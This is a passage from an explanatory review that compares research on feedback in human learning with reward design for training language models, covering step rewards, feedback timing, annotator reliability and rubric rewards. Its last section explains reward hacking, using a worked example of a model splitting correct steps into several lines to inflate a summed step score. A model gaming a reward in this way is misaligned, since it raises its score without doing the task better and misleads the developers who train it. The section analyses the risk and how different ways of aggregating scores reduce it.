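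Step marks could either protect or reduce the variety of answers. A marker who judges whether each step is valid would penalise only the slips in the box solutions, not the choice of method. An automatic check against a reference solution, like the one Palandye and colleagues used, would penalise the box method every time and narrow the answers faster than an outcome reward. Variety therefore depends more on what the marks count as correct than on how many marks there are.

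It also matters whether the feedback rewards or penalises. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* traces the collapse mainly to tokens with a positive advantage, and *Differential Smoothing* cites work in which penalising wrong answers preserved variety. These findings are a reason to use step marks mainly to penalise errors. This matches Ohlsson's result with people, though the mechanisms have little in common.

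Developers can also reward variety directly. In *Rewarding the Rare*, a language model sorts the solutions to a problem by strategy, and correct solutions that use a rare strategy receive larger updates. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a method that adds a bonus for final answers the model has seldom given. Both methods work with one score per answer. So did the rubric rewards of Mang and colleagues, which raised the share of problems a model solved at least once in many tries. Developers therefore don't need to mark each step to keep a model exploring.

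#### Unfamiliar tasks

The claim about human learners covers new conditions as well as the loss of feedback, and there is little evidence on whether it holds for models in new conditions. Lightman and colleagues tested on recent exam questions, but a reward model was still choosing among finished solutions, so the feedback had not been withdrawn. Palandye and colleagues trained and tested their solver on the same kind of school problem, so the conditions were not new.

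The closest parallel to the trainees' difficulty is Kim and colleagues' finding that training with full solutions hurt performance. But performance suffered on the practice problems too, so the finding doesn't show the predicted combination of better practice and worse transfer. Full solutions were also a different kind of feedback from marks on the model's own steps.

None of these experiments directly tests whether step rewards make a model less able to cope with unfamiliar problems. Such a test would train copies of one model on the same problems for the same number of updates. One copy would receive outcome rewards, another marks for valid steps, and a third the same marks on fewer and fewer problems as training went on, like the learners whose feedback faded. The researchers would then take three measurements:

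- the number of different correct methods among, say, 64 solutions to each familiar problem;
- accuracy on a kind of problem that was absent from training, with one try and with many;
- the share of solutions that the model can rescue when it has to continue from a wrong step that someone else wrote.

The last measurement covers the skill Goodman and Wood's trainees failed to learn, how to respond when things were going badly. A model that receives a mark on every step may soon make so few mistakes in training that it gets little practice in recovering from them. If the claim about people held for models, the copy marked on every step would do better on familiar problems but worse on unfamiliar ones and on recovering from mistakes, and gradually withdrawing the marks would eliminate the difference.

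## Whether the timing of feedback matters

Fine-grained feedback often comes early, since a tutoring program that checks each step usually responds at once. Some of the benefit that researchers attribute to feedback being fine-grained could therefore come from its timing.

### The same day or days later

*Timing of Feedback and Verbal Learning* (Kulik and Kulik, 1988) combined 53 studies and found that the better timing depended on the type of study. In classrooms, with real quizzes and course material, students usually learned more from immediate feedback. In experiments on learning the content of a test, delayed feedback usually worked better. Some experiments on memorising lists favoured immediate feedback, and others favoured delayed feedback.

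*Learning from Feedback* (Smith and Kimball, 2010) reports that eight of the studies in that collection used multiple-choice tests and retested people after five to seven days. Delayed feedback led to better scores than immediate feedback in seven of them. The classroom results may conflict with these because people in an experiment have to look at the delayed feedback, while a student who gets a quiz back days later may glance at the grade and put it away.

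The 2015 meta-analysis *Effects of feedback in a computer-based learning environment* also found smaller effects when feedback was delayed. Immediate feedback seemed to work better for simple recall, and delayed feedback for harder learning, but this interaction wasn't statistically significant.

The largest classroom test found practically no difference between immediate and delayed feedback. In *ManyClasses 1*, Fyfe, de Leeuw and colleagues (2021) ran the same randomised experiment in 38 college classes, giving students feedback on assignments either immediately or a few days later. The classes covered 17 disciplines at five universities and had 2,081 students (Campus Technology, *Indiana U Researchers Create New Model for Studying Student Learning at Scale*, 2021). The average effect of immediate feedback on later class assessments was 0.002 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from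 −0.05 to 0.05. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, neither timing is likely to have an average advantage of more than half a point.

The average effect could be zero even if delay helped in some classes and hurt in others. Fyfe and colleagues checked 40 characteristics of classes and students that they had chosen in advance, and found no credible evidence that any of them changed the effect of timing. They did see hints of a modest advantage for delay in kinds of class that were rare in the study.

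The Learning Scientists, a website about research on learning, describes a course in which students who received delayed feedback did about 8% better on exams that asked them to apply their knowledge to new problems. The students disliked the delay, and some thought it had hurt their learning. But a result from one course is weak evidence for delaying feedback when there was no average difference across 38 classes.

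Shorter delays don't seem to matter much either. Ryan, Judd and colleagues (2024), in *Timing's not everything*, gave 41 medical students explanations either after each multiple-choice question or after a block of questions. Timing made no discernible difference to how the students did on new questions, immediately afterwards or a week later, whether those questions were similar to the originals or less so. The sample was small, but each student experienced both timings, which makes the comparison more sensitive than one between two separate groups.

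### Why waiting might help or harm

Delaying feedback can help by spacing out study. People remember material better when they study it on separate occasions than all at once. *Distributed practice in verbal recall tasks* (2006), a meta-analysis of 317 experiments, found that the best gap between study sessions grows with the time until the test. A student who solves the pencil problem on Monday and sees it again on Friday with the answer has studied it twice. If the test date is fixed, delayed feedback also comes closer to the test, so the student has less time to forget it.

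Waiting also gives students a chance to correct themselves. A student who has written that the shop sells 60 pencils might notice the mistake while working out the number of packs, and learn something about checking their work. An immediate correction from a tutor would have made that checking unnecessary. Even a student who doesn't notice the mistake may have half forgotten the wrong answer by Friday, so it interferes less with remembering the right one.

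The main danger of delayed feedback is that students keep practicing their mistakes. A student who thinks "the rest" means the broken pencils may solve twenty more problems the same way before getting the first one back. By then the misreading has become a habit, and the student may not remember where the 60 came from.

Which effect is stronger probably depends on what students do while they wait for feedback. A delay of a few days adds spacing and does little harm if they do no related work, but it could do a lot of harm if they keep practising the same mistake. Courses differ in this, so a general rule favouring immediate or delayed feedback was perhaps never likely.

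### Feedback in the middle of a task

Researchers also mean different things by "immediate" feedback. *The timing of corrective feedback in second language learning* (Li, Ou and Lee, 2025) found three meanings in studies of the subject: during a task instead of after it; right after an error instead of, say, a week later; and right after a lesson instead of after some practice.

Swart, Nielen and Sikkema-de Jong (2019), in *Supporting learning from text*, compared two kinds of feedback that most studies would both call immediate. Some readers answered questions and received feedback between parts of a text, and others only after finishing it. Across 100 comparisons with readers who got no feedback, the average effect was 0.23 during reading and 0.46 afterwards. The content of the feedback mattered only in the second case:

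| Feedback | During reading | After reading |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| The correct answer | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| Elaborated feedback | 0.25 | 0.92 |

The differences in the "during reading" column are not significant, and the 0.92 is an average of only six comparisons. Swart and colleagues suggest that interruptions take up the working memory that readers need to form a coherent picture of the text. If so, an explanation helps most after the reader has formed that picture.

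The advantage of waiting until the end is uncertain, however, because it comes from comparing different studies. Feedback during reading was more common in studies of secondary-school students than in studies of university students, and feedback of either kind helped the younger group much less (0.09 compared with 0.50). In the only experiment that compared the two timings directly, feedback during reading worked better, though each condition had only ten students.

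Li and colleagues report that correcting learners during a foreign-language conversation generally worked better than correcting them afterwards, although several studies found no difference. A learner who hears the correct form during the conversation can compare it with the mistake and use it in the next sentence. In grammar and vocabulary drills, where each item is separate, four small studies found no difference between immediate and delayed correction.

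Solving a problem step by step is closer to conversation than to reading, because each step uses the one before. Corbett and Anderson (2001), in *Locus of feedback control in computer-based tutoring*, tested four versions of a programming tutor:

- It flagged each error at once and required an immediate correction.
- It flagged each error at once and let students decide when to correct it.
- It checked the work only when students asked.
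- It gave no help with individual steps.

Students in the first group finished the problems fastest, but the three groups with help scored equally well on the tests. Immediate correction saved time without any measured loss of learning, contrary to what the guidance hypothesis would suggest. *The Effect of Feedback Control on Learning to Program* reports an earlier experiment with four similar conditions, in which all the groups had the same average time and final test scores. Supporters of local feedback would find this result hard to explain, since one of the groups had no tutoring.

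#### Letting students make the mistake first

Mathan and Koedinger (2005), in *Fostering the Intelligent Novice*, agree that students need practice in catching their own errors, but think delaying feedback is the wrong way to provide it. They propose that the tutor compare students with an "intelligent novice", who sometimes makes a reasonable mistake, notices it and repairs it, instead of with an expert, who gets each step right.

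A tutor built on this idea would let the student write "60 pencils". If the student went on without checking the result, the tutor would help them find and correct the mistake. The feedback would come promptly after the missed check rather than right after the error.

Students who used a tutor of this kind understood the principles better and did better on tests of transfer and retention. But the tutor also guided them through finding and correcting errors, so the benefit may come from that guidance as much as from the chance to make them. The comparison is good evidence for teaching error correction, but it provides little evidence about the effect of delaying feedback by itself.

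### Three delays in training a model

For a language model, "delay" can mean the number of tokens between a mistake and the reward, the time between writing an answer and updating the weights, or whether the reward comes before or after the model can correct itself. Developers can change each of these independently.

#### Tokens between a mistake and its reward

Proximal policy optimization trains a critic, the additional model that estimates the expected reward at each token. Its usual way of computing the advantage adds up changes in the critic's estimate:

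A_t = δ_t + λ × δ_(t+1) + λ² × δ_(t+2) + …

Here δ_t is how much the estimate changes at token t, and the last δ compares the actual reward with the critic's final estimate. The decay λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.95, the setting that *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) used to train a reasoning model, the reward loses 5% of its strength at every token on the way back:

| Decay per token | 10 tokens earlier | 100 tokens earlier | 1,000 tokens earlier |
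|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1 (no decay) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A good critic can make up for this loss. In the earlier rollout example, writing "60" cut the chance of success from 46% to 2%. If the critic's estimate drops by the same amount at that token, the token receives the full −0.44, long before a program checks the answer. If the estimate doesn't drop there, it stays at 46% until the final result brings it down to 0. With a decay of 0.95 and 100 tokens in between, the "60" then receives −0.46 × 0.006, or about −0.003.

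Without decay (λ = 1), it receives the whole −0.46, but so does every other token in the solution, right or wrong. Lowering λ shifts reliance from the final result to the critic. *TPPO* (2026), whose main experiments use no decay, shows that a token's undecayed signal, averaged over many answers, equals the token's true effect on the chance of success. It also warns that with a lower λ, the critic's errors about nearby tokens can distort the update.

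The critic has to learn from the final result too. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) notes that if the critic's training targets use the same decay, almost none of the reward reaches the early tokens of a long answer, so the critic learns little about them. The paper therefore favours a λ of 1 for training the critic. Group-relative training avoids this problem because it gives every token the same credit.

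A mark at the end of step 3 might come ten tokens after the mistake instead of a hundred, and would keep 60% of its strength instead of 0.6%. Part of the advantage of step rewards in such experiments could therefore come from the decay setting, and removing the decay would be cheaper than paying for marks. In the toxicity experiment by Wu and colleagues, where texts had at most 48 tokens, a decay of 0.95 would still have left the final reward with about 9% of its strength at the first token.

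Developers can also discount the reward itself, so that later rewards count for less. This discount, γ, changes the goal of training, whereas λ changes only how the algorithm estimates progress towards it. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) gave each kind of reward its own discount. A steep discount worked better for a repetition penalty, because it concentrated the penalty on the repeated words, but the reward for a correct answer worked better with little discount. With a steeper discount on that reward, the model switched approaches more often, abandoning those that didn't seem to lead to the answer immediately.

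These delays are measured in tokens rather than time. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains that for an agent, the usual decay applies to each token the model writes but not to text from its environment. With a decay factor of 0.95, a 50-token message from the model between an action and its reward reduces the reward to 8% of its value. A web page of any length, or an hour's wait for it to load, doesn't reduce it at all. For a student waiting for homework to be returned, however, the delay depends on the hours that pass, regardless of how many words are written.

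#### Time between an answer and the update

Most of the reasons delay affects students don't apply to the time between a model's answer and the weight update, even though that delay looks most like homework returned a week late. A model doesn't forget between the answer and the update, so the delay can't produce the benefits of spacing. Uncorrected practice doesn't entrench a mistake either. A model can write "the shop sells 60 pencils" ten thousand times without becoming more likely to write it again, as long as nobody trains it on those answers.

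The problem with old feedback is that other updates may have changed the model since it wrote the answer. Suppose it wrote "60" in step 3 with a probability of 60%, and after training on other problems the probability is 30%. The old sample now contains the mistake twice as often as the current model would make it. Proximal policy optimization corrects for this by weighting each token by

new probability ÷ old probability = 30% ÷ 60% = 0.5

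This works well when the two models are similar. If the current model often uses a method that the old one used once in a thousand answers, a few old answers receive very large weights and the estimate becomes unreliable. The algorithm limits how much these weights can influence an update, which keeps training stable but discards some information.

A smaller mismatch can arise even with fresh answers. In large training systems, one copy of the model generates the answers and another receives the updates, and the two may assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. As Lambert explains, this difference adds a drift that moves the weights in the same way whichever token the first copy generated, but a correction term removes it.

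Human feedback is often collected long before a model is trained on it. In the question-answering experiment by Wu and colleagues, people made all their marks before reinforcement learning began, so the marks could become less useful as the model's answers grew less like the ones people had read. Kleine Buening and colleagues also trained on an existing collection of user messages, and their models still improved. Models can evidently learn something from old comments, but measuring how much less useful age makes those comments would require comparing copies of a model trained on fresh comments with copies trained on old ones.

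#### Before or after the model corrects itself

Reasoning models often change their minds in the middle of an answer. The next table continues the wrong pencil solution, but this time the model notices its mistake in step 5. The middle columns show three ways to mark it, and the last gives invented chances of success for a model that often catches such mistakes, starting from 90%:

| Step | Everything after an error is wrong | A repair counts | Right if any of eight rollouts succeeds | Chance of success afterwards |
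|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 240 pencils | right | right | right | 90% |
| 2. 60 are broken | right | right | right | 90% |
| 3. The shop sells 60 | wrong | wrong | right | 70% |
| 4. 60 ÷ 6 = 10 packs | wrong | wrong | right | 65% |
| 5. "Wait, those are the broken ones. It sells 180." | wrong | right | right | 97% |
| 6. 180 ÷ 6 = 30 packs | wrong | right | right | 99% |
| 7. 60 dollars | wrong | right | right | 100% |

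Many step scorers were trained on data in which labelling stopped at the first error. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, tested three of them on solutions that all had the right answer. The best scorer accepted 98% of the solutions without any errors and 88% of those in which the model had made an error and corrected it. For the other two, the acceptance rate fell from 93% to 59% and from 79% to 27%.

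Yang and colleagues then had a language model label 1.7 million samples by the rule in the "repair counts" column. A step is wrong if it builds on a mistake, and right if it corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach. They ranked each solution by the score of its last step, because using its lowest score would still count against every solution that repaired a mistake. When their scorer chose among 64 answers to each problem in a MATH test set, 81.6% of its choices were right, compared with 77.8% for the best alternative. When they used it to guide the writing of solutions step by step, it led by only one point. They didn't use the scores to train the model that wrote the answers.

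Labels from rollouts have the opposite problem. A model that continues from step 3 may correct the error and still reach 60 dollars, so the false step looks harmless. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a language model to check whether each successful continuation succeeded by revising the step in question. If it did, that success no longer counts in the step's favour.

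Whether to penalize a corrected error depends on what developers want the model to learn. If a model always catches this misreading, the mistake doesn't lower its success rate, so an outcome reward doesn't discourage it. Immediate penalties would make the answers shorter and cleaner, but they could also discourage the model from trying approaches it isn't sure about. In the study by Xie and colleagues, the model trained with step scores repeated and corrected itself less, which could reflect either effect.

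The changes in the last column are a compromise. Step 3 loses 0.20 and step 5 gains 0.32, so training discourages the mistake and encourages the repair. The changes over the whole solution add up to 0.10, the same total as for a solution that was correct throughout, so the model gains nothing by making mistakes in order to fix them.

Another option is to judge the state of the argument instead of each sentence. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) starts from the principle that one wrong step makes a solution wrong, but concedes that this fails when a later step repairs the error. It proposes treating the reasoning as a graph of claims that the model can add, change or delete. After step 5, the claim that the shop sells 60 pencils is no longer in the graph, so there is no error left to penalise.

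Developers can also wait until the answer is finished to give feedback. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes an existing scheme that gives every correct answer full reward, even if the model made errors and repaired them along the way. A wrong answer receives partial credit for the share of its steps that come before the first error, which is two out of five for the original pencil solution. The model therefore has the whole answer in which to correct an error before it lowers the reward, and the partial credit can still distinguish between attempts when all of them fail.

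Of the three delays, this one is the most like a delay in education, specifically the pause in Mathan and Koedinger's tutor rather than the week's wait for homework to come back. In both cases the learner can act on a mistake before getting feedback. But students may learn from catching the error even if nobody comments, while a model's weights change only if the reward covers the correction.

*Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) rewards the correction itself. Its scoring rules require the model to judge its earlier step truthfully, locate the error and propose how to proceed. "Those are the broken ones. It sells 180" would score well. The model would lose credit for writing only "This is wrong", or for inventing an error in a correct step.

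## Whether people can judge parts as reliably as wholes

The value of feedback on a single step or phrase depends on how well people can judge that part, because they can only comment on what they notice. A tutor who overlooks a mistake in one step of a student's solution can't help the student correct it, even if the tutor comments promptly.

A judgement is reliable if another judge, or the same judge on another day, would reach it too. It is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Two markers who both misread "the rest" as the broken pencils will agree that step 3 is right, so their marks are reliable but not valid.

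### Choosing the better of two essays

Teachers also choose between judging parts and judging wholes. In holistic scoring, a teacher gives an essay one mark, while in analytic scoring the teacher uses a rubric to give separate marks for qualities such as argument and grammar. Comparative judgement is also holistic, but assessors only choose the better of two pieces of work. The Bradley-Terry formula, which developers use to fit reward models, then converts many of these choices into a score for each piece.

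Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, reanalysed 101 sets of comparisons, most of them from education. For one measure of reliability, they split the assessors into two random groups, computed scores from each group's choices and correlated the results. The median correlation was 0.79. The other measure uses the margin of error of the scores:

reliability = (variance of the scores − average squared error) ÷ variance of the scores

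For example, with a variance of 4 and an average squared error of 0.8, the reliability is 0.80. The median on this measure was 0.91. The first measure is lower partly because each group supplies only half the choices. A standard correction, 2 × 0.79 ÷ (1 + 0.79), raises it to 0.88. The second measure is somewhat too high because in at least 19 of the sets an algorithm chose pairs based on earlier results, which is known to inflate this measure.

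Both measures describe scores built from many choices, and a single choice is much less reliable. An earlier meta-analysis cited by Kinnear and colleagues estimated that each piece has to appear in 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70 and in 26 to 37 for 0.90. In the question-answering experiment by Wu and colleagues, a worker compares four model answers in all six pairs, so each answer appears in only three comparisons. Preference training can work with so few because the reward model computes its scores from the text, so each choice, including a mistaken one, also affects the scores of similar answers.

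Adding comparisons improves reliability less when judges have different preferences. In three sessions where ordinary people compared coffees, ice creams or pizzas, reliability stayed below 0.80 even though each product appeared in more than 100 comparisons. Preferences between chatbot answers are probably also partly a matter of taste.

It is less clear that comparisons are more reliable than marking with a rubric. When six raters spent equal time on 12 texts with each method, reliability was 0.30 with the rubric and 0.84 with comparisons. But the 0.30 probably describes agreement between individual raters, while the 0.84 describes scores that combine all six. If so, averaging the six raters' rubric marks would give a reliability of about 0.72. Schools Week's *New method of exams marking could transform teachers workload* reports that Ofqual, England's exams regulator, found comparisons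 as reliable as traditional marking but no faster. They were faster than having two examiners mark every essay, and no less reliable.

The two methods can also reward different things. In an assessment of how well students understood a chemistry experiment, comparisons gave more weight than marking to scientific understanding and less to factual recall. This may be because facts are easier to list in a mark scheme.

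### Marking errors in translations

Machine translation offers a more direct test, because researchers have had professionals judge the same texts both ways. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) used ten sets of English-to-German translations and ten sets of Chinese-to-English translations, including some by humans, from the 2020 competition of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Professional translators highlighted up to five errors in each segment, usually a sentence or two, and gave each error a category and a severity. The penalty was 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major error and 25 for a hopelessly garbled segment. Crowd workers and a separate group of professionals gave each segment a single rating from 0 to 6.

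The table shows how some of the English-German translations ranked out of ten:

| Translation | Original competition | Crowd workers, overall rating | Professionals, overall rating | Professionals, error marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human P (a free paraphrase) | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Tohoku (machine) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| OPPO (machine) | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

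The error marks changed the competition's ranking considerably. The free paraphrase rose from last place to third, ahead of every machine. For Chinese-English, the new ranking was even negatively correlated with the original. But the professionals' overall ratings led to nearly the same ranking as the error marks, so most of the change came from using experts rather than from marking individual errors.

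The two professional rankings agree partly because of how Freitag and colleagues chose the penalties. They tried several weightings and preferred one that gave stable rankings and also matched the professionals' overall ratings. With 10 points for a major error instead of 5, the match disappeared. Adding up local marks requires deciding how bad each kind of error is, and they based that decision partly on holistic judgements.

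The error marks made individual scores more reliable. In English-German, agreement between professionals was 0.58 for scores based on error marks and 0.30 for overall ratings. In Chinese-English, the figures were 0.41 and 0.17. The comparison may overstate the advantage of error marks, because Freitag and colleagues first sorted the scores based on them into seven broad bands, and most English-German segments probably fell into the lowest two. Error marking also cost three times as much. Freitag and colleagues conclude that professionals' overall ratings are good enough for a competition, but that error marks are needed to separate systems of similar quality.

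#### What later methods kept

In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) simplified the method. Their annotators highlight errors and label each one major or minor, but don't assign categories. They then score the whole segment from 0 to 100 with their marks visible.

One example shows why a sum of marks can mislead. A system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" with the German verb for entering data. This confusion made two words wrong, so the annotator marked two errors, but still gave the sentence 70 out of 100. In a test on 13 sets of English-German translations, the annotators' overall scores agreed better with an earlier expert ranking than the sums of their marks did. The method also took 34 seconds per segment, about a third less than the 49 seconds needed for full error marking.

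When annotators using the full method marked the same translations again two months later, only about 30% of the errors they marked overlapped with errors they had marked the first time, and 8% also had the same severity and detailed category. Rankings can be reliable despite this inconsistency because they average over thousands of segments. Training on local marks also averages over many examples, so misplaced marks mostly add noise, unless annotators regularly overlook the same kind of error.

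People can also notice that something is wrong without marking it. Kocmi and colleagues replaced parts of some translations with random words. With the simplified method, annotators gave the damaged version a lower score in 86% of cases but marked the nonsense in only 56%. With the full method, which has no separate overall score, they marked it in 76% of cases, and the resulting score was worse in 78%. A developer who collected only the marks from the simplified method would miss many problems that the annotators had noticed.

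How much annotators find depends heavily on who they are and how long they take. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, had 13 professional translators judge English-Russian translations without time pressure. A second group, with good English but no required translation experience, used Kocmi and colleagues' simplified method, as the annotators in the 2024 WMT competition had done:

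| Annotators | Median time per segment | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 competition | 34 seconds | 0.65 |
| Second group, same method | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 |
| Professional translators | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 |

The first two groups used the same method, so the fivefold difference in errors marked comes mainly from the people and the time they took. A higher count doesn't prove better judgement, since stricter annotators also mark more errors. But the professionals' marks statistically distinguished all eight sets of translations from one another, while the competition annotators' marks separated them into only four groups.

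The professionals gave separate overall scores for accuracy and fluency. On the average of the two, the human translation practically tied with the best machine for first place. On error points, which were based on the same people's marks on the same texts, it ranked third, behind two machines. Popov and colleagues suggest that the best machines may now be more accurate than human translators but less fluent, a difference that can't be seen in a single score.

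### Labelling steps and sentences

Careful readers also disagree about the steps in a calculation, even though these look easier to judge than phrases in a translation. In the DeepMind study by Uesato and colleagues, when at least one of two raters found a faulty step in a solution where the outcome-trained model had reached the right answer, both did in only about a quarter of cases.

Recchia and colleagues had experts check every sentence of 452 arguments that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written about law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. The reviewers nearly always worked independently:

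| Field | Reviewers per sentence | Nobody objected | One reviewer objected | Two or more objected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 2 | 55% | 20% | 25% |
| Lojban | 2 | 27% | 16% | 57% |
| Contract law | 3 | 44% | 17% | 39% |
| Evidence law | 3 | 41% | 23% | 36% |

In surgery, the two reviewers agreed on 80% of sentences, but much of that agreement was on sentences neither objected to. Only one reviewer objected to 44% of the sentences that drew any objection. If both reviewers objected equally often, their agreement is about 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is slightly higher than the 0.47 for whole-answer preferences in the text-span study by CH-Wang and colleagues, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

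Some disagreements are about the standard, so more careful reading would not remove them. One Lojban expert rejected both possible answers to 18 of the 48 questions because they broke a rule that speakers of the language dispute. Steps 4 and 5 of the pencil solution raise the same kind of problem, because they are correct calculations with a wrong number.

Whole answers can be just as hard to judge when no program can check them. Recchia and colleagues also gave clinicians 319 medical exam questions with GPT-4's answers and reasoning. They chose the questions so that 80% of GPT-4's answers were wrong. The clinicians could search the internet and took a median of 29 minutes per question, but each agreed with the official answer only 51% to 59% of the time. Some official answers may have been wrong, or may have reflected American rather than British practice.

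GPT-4's reasoning may also have misled the clinicians. Partway through, the researchers told them that the model did badly on these questions. The one clinician who answered every question then agreed with GPT-4 less often and with the official answers more often (58% of the time, up from 46%). The others hardly changed. So the main advantage of outcome rewards, that the judgement is nearly always right, applies mostly to problems with checkable answers.

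Automatic step labels have different faults from human ones. More rollouts make the labels more repeatable, but no better a measure of whether a step is correct. The labels make easily repaired mistakes look harmless, and they can make a valid step towards a difficult method look bad. This may partly explain why the reward model trained on such labels did so much worse than the one trained on human labels in Fan and colleagues' comparison.

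### Rubrics as rewards

Developers can also break a judgement down by quality instead of by place. With a rubric-based reward, a judge, usually a language model, decides separately whether the answer meets each of several criteria. In the most common version, the reward is the share of the available points that the answer earns:

R = Σ_j w_j × G_j ÷ Σ_j w_j

G_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and w_j is the number of points for that criterion. A rubric for the pencil problem might look like this:

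| Criterion | Points | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the number of broken pencils | 1 | met |
| Sells only the unbroken pencils | 3 | not met |
| Works out packs and price correctly from its own numbers | 2 | met |
| Arrives at 60 dollars | 4 | not met |

The wrong solution earns 3 of the 10 points, so its reward is 0.3. The third criterion specifies in advance how to treat steps 4 and 5. The rubric makes the judgement more specific, but in ordinary group-relative training it does not make the training signal more local.

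*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, treats the choice of what to judge as independent of how to judge it. A judge can assess the final answer or each step, and can do either using one overall judgement, separate scores for several qualities, or yes-or-no criteria. The survey classifies the step marks in *Let's Verify Step by Step* as holistic because each step receives a single overall verdict.

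#### How far to trust the verdicts

Yes-or-no criteria seem fairly easy to judge consistently. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) checked 600 of GPT-4o's verdicts by hand. They agreed with 90.9% of them, counting each criterion by its weight, and most disagreements concerned softer criteria such as completeness and clarity. When they used the total scores to choose the better of two answers, they agreed with GPT-4o on 48 of 50 pairs. Totals can be more reliable than single verdicts because some mistakes cancel out. But the researchers had deliberately included very good and very bad answers, which probably made many of the pairs easy to judge.

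Rubrics take more work to apply, since each answer may need a separate verdict on every criterion. The same researchers reduced this work by training a simple classifier on the internal activations of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, using GPT-4o's verdicts as labels. Training another model with rewards from this classifier raised that model's rubric score on science questions from 0.232 to 0.643. Using an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts instead raised the score to 0.594, and judging took 10.7 times as long.

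The choice of judge affects training results even when the rubric stays the same. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model with identical rubrics and five different judges, each of which read the whole rubric and gave one rating. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, the untrained model scored 0.257 and the trained copies scored between 0.296 and 0.339. The gap between the highest and lowest scores among the trained copies was as large as the lowest-scoring copy's gain over the untrained model.

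Averaging two judges didn't solve the problem. The resulting model scored 0.307, between the models trained with either judge alone. Liu and colleagues then took the roughly 5% of answers on which the two judges disagreed most and gave them the average reward of their group, so they had no effect on training. This raised the score to 0.347. Their best version, which also gave more weight to confident judges, reached 0.364. On science questions, however, the best pair of judges beat the best single judge by only 0.412 to 0.406, a difference of less than one question on a test of about 99.

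Developers could do the same with human step labels, leaving out the sentences on which reviewers disagree. In the surgery arguments, that would remove a fifth of the sentences, probably including some with subtle errors that only one reviewer noticed.

Chen and colleagues report that checklists consistently outperform reward models that give a single score. The experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Xie, Zhao and colleagues can't confirm this because they mainly compare judges that all use rubrics. A fair test would have the same judge score the same answers with and without the list of criteria, and then train a model on each set of scores.

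#### What a sum leaves out

A sum treats two answers with the same number of points as equally good, even if they meet different criteria. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replaced it with a method from educational testing. Exam designers estimate how difficult each question is and how sharply it separates strong students from weak ones. Applied to a rubric, this gives the probability that an answer of quality z meets criterion j:

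P_j = Φ(a_j × (z − b_j))

Here b_j is the criterion's difficulty, a_j is how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An answer whose quality equals b_j has a 50% chance of meeting the criterion. The reward is the value of z that best fits the pattern of verdicts, assuming in advance that most answers are near average. Two answers with equal points can therefore receive different rewards.

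Averaged over four datasets, the resulting model met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than one trained on ordinary sums. On hard medical and science criteria, the gain was 2.8 to 5.6 points. Each condition was run only once, so the 1.7-point gain in particular could reflect variation between runs.

The method can also save judging time by selecting the criteria whose verdicts should be most informative about the given answers, much as an adaptive exam selects its next question. A model trained this way with half as many verdicts scored within 0.1 points of one trained on ordinary sums of all the verdicts.

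Yazdani and colleagues assume that all the criteria in a rubric reflect one underlying quality. This assumption is plausible for a mathematics problem, because someone who understands the question is more likely to get every part right. It fits translation less well if the best machines really are more accurate than people but less fluent, because no single value of z can then describe both differences.

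## Whether step scores are easier to exploit

Training on a score reinforces whatever raises it, including reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing the task better. Checking the final answer leaves little room for this, because extra text can't make a wrong answer correct. Step scores are easier to exploit because the model decides how many steps to write, and a trained scorer, which can be wrong, usually judges each one. DeepSeek's team gave this risk as one reason for not using step scores in R1.

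### One step split into three

Suppose every correct step earns one point, so a correct five-step solution to the pencil problem earns 5. Its third step, "the shop sells 180 pencils", could also take up three lines:

- Some of the 240 pencils are broken.
- The shop can't sell the broken ones.
- 240 − 60 = 180, so it sells 180.

All three lines are true, so the step now earns 3 points. Splitting every step this way triples the reward to 15. The solution based on a misreading of "the rest", split the same way, has one error among fifteen steps and earns 14 points, nearly three times as much as the short correct one.

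Other ways of combining the marks change this incentive. The last row uses the earlier example, in which the chance of success started at 46%:

| Reward | Correct, 5 steps | Correct, 15 steps | One error in 5 steps | One error in 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the points | 5 | 15 | 4 | 14 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Lowest mark | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total change in the chance of success | +0.54 | +0.54 | −0.46 | −0.46 |

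Averaging step scores removes the reward for splitting a correct solution into more steps, but adding correct steps can still raise the average of a flawed solution. The lowest step score doesn't depend on length, though a nearly empty answer may contain no bad step. If each step is scored by how much it changes the chance of success, a step that only restates the problem earns nothing because it doesn't change that chance.

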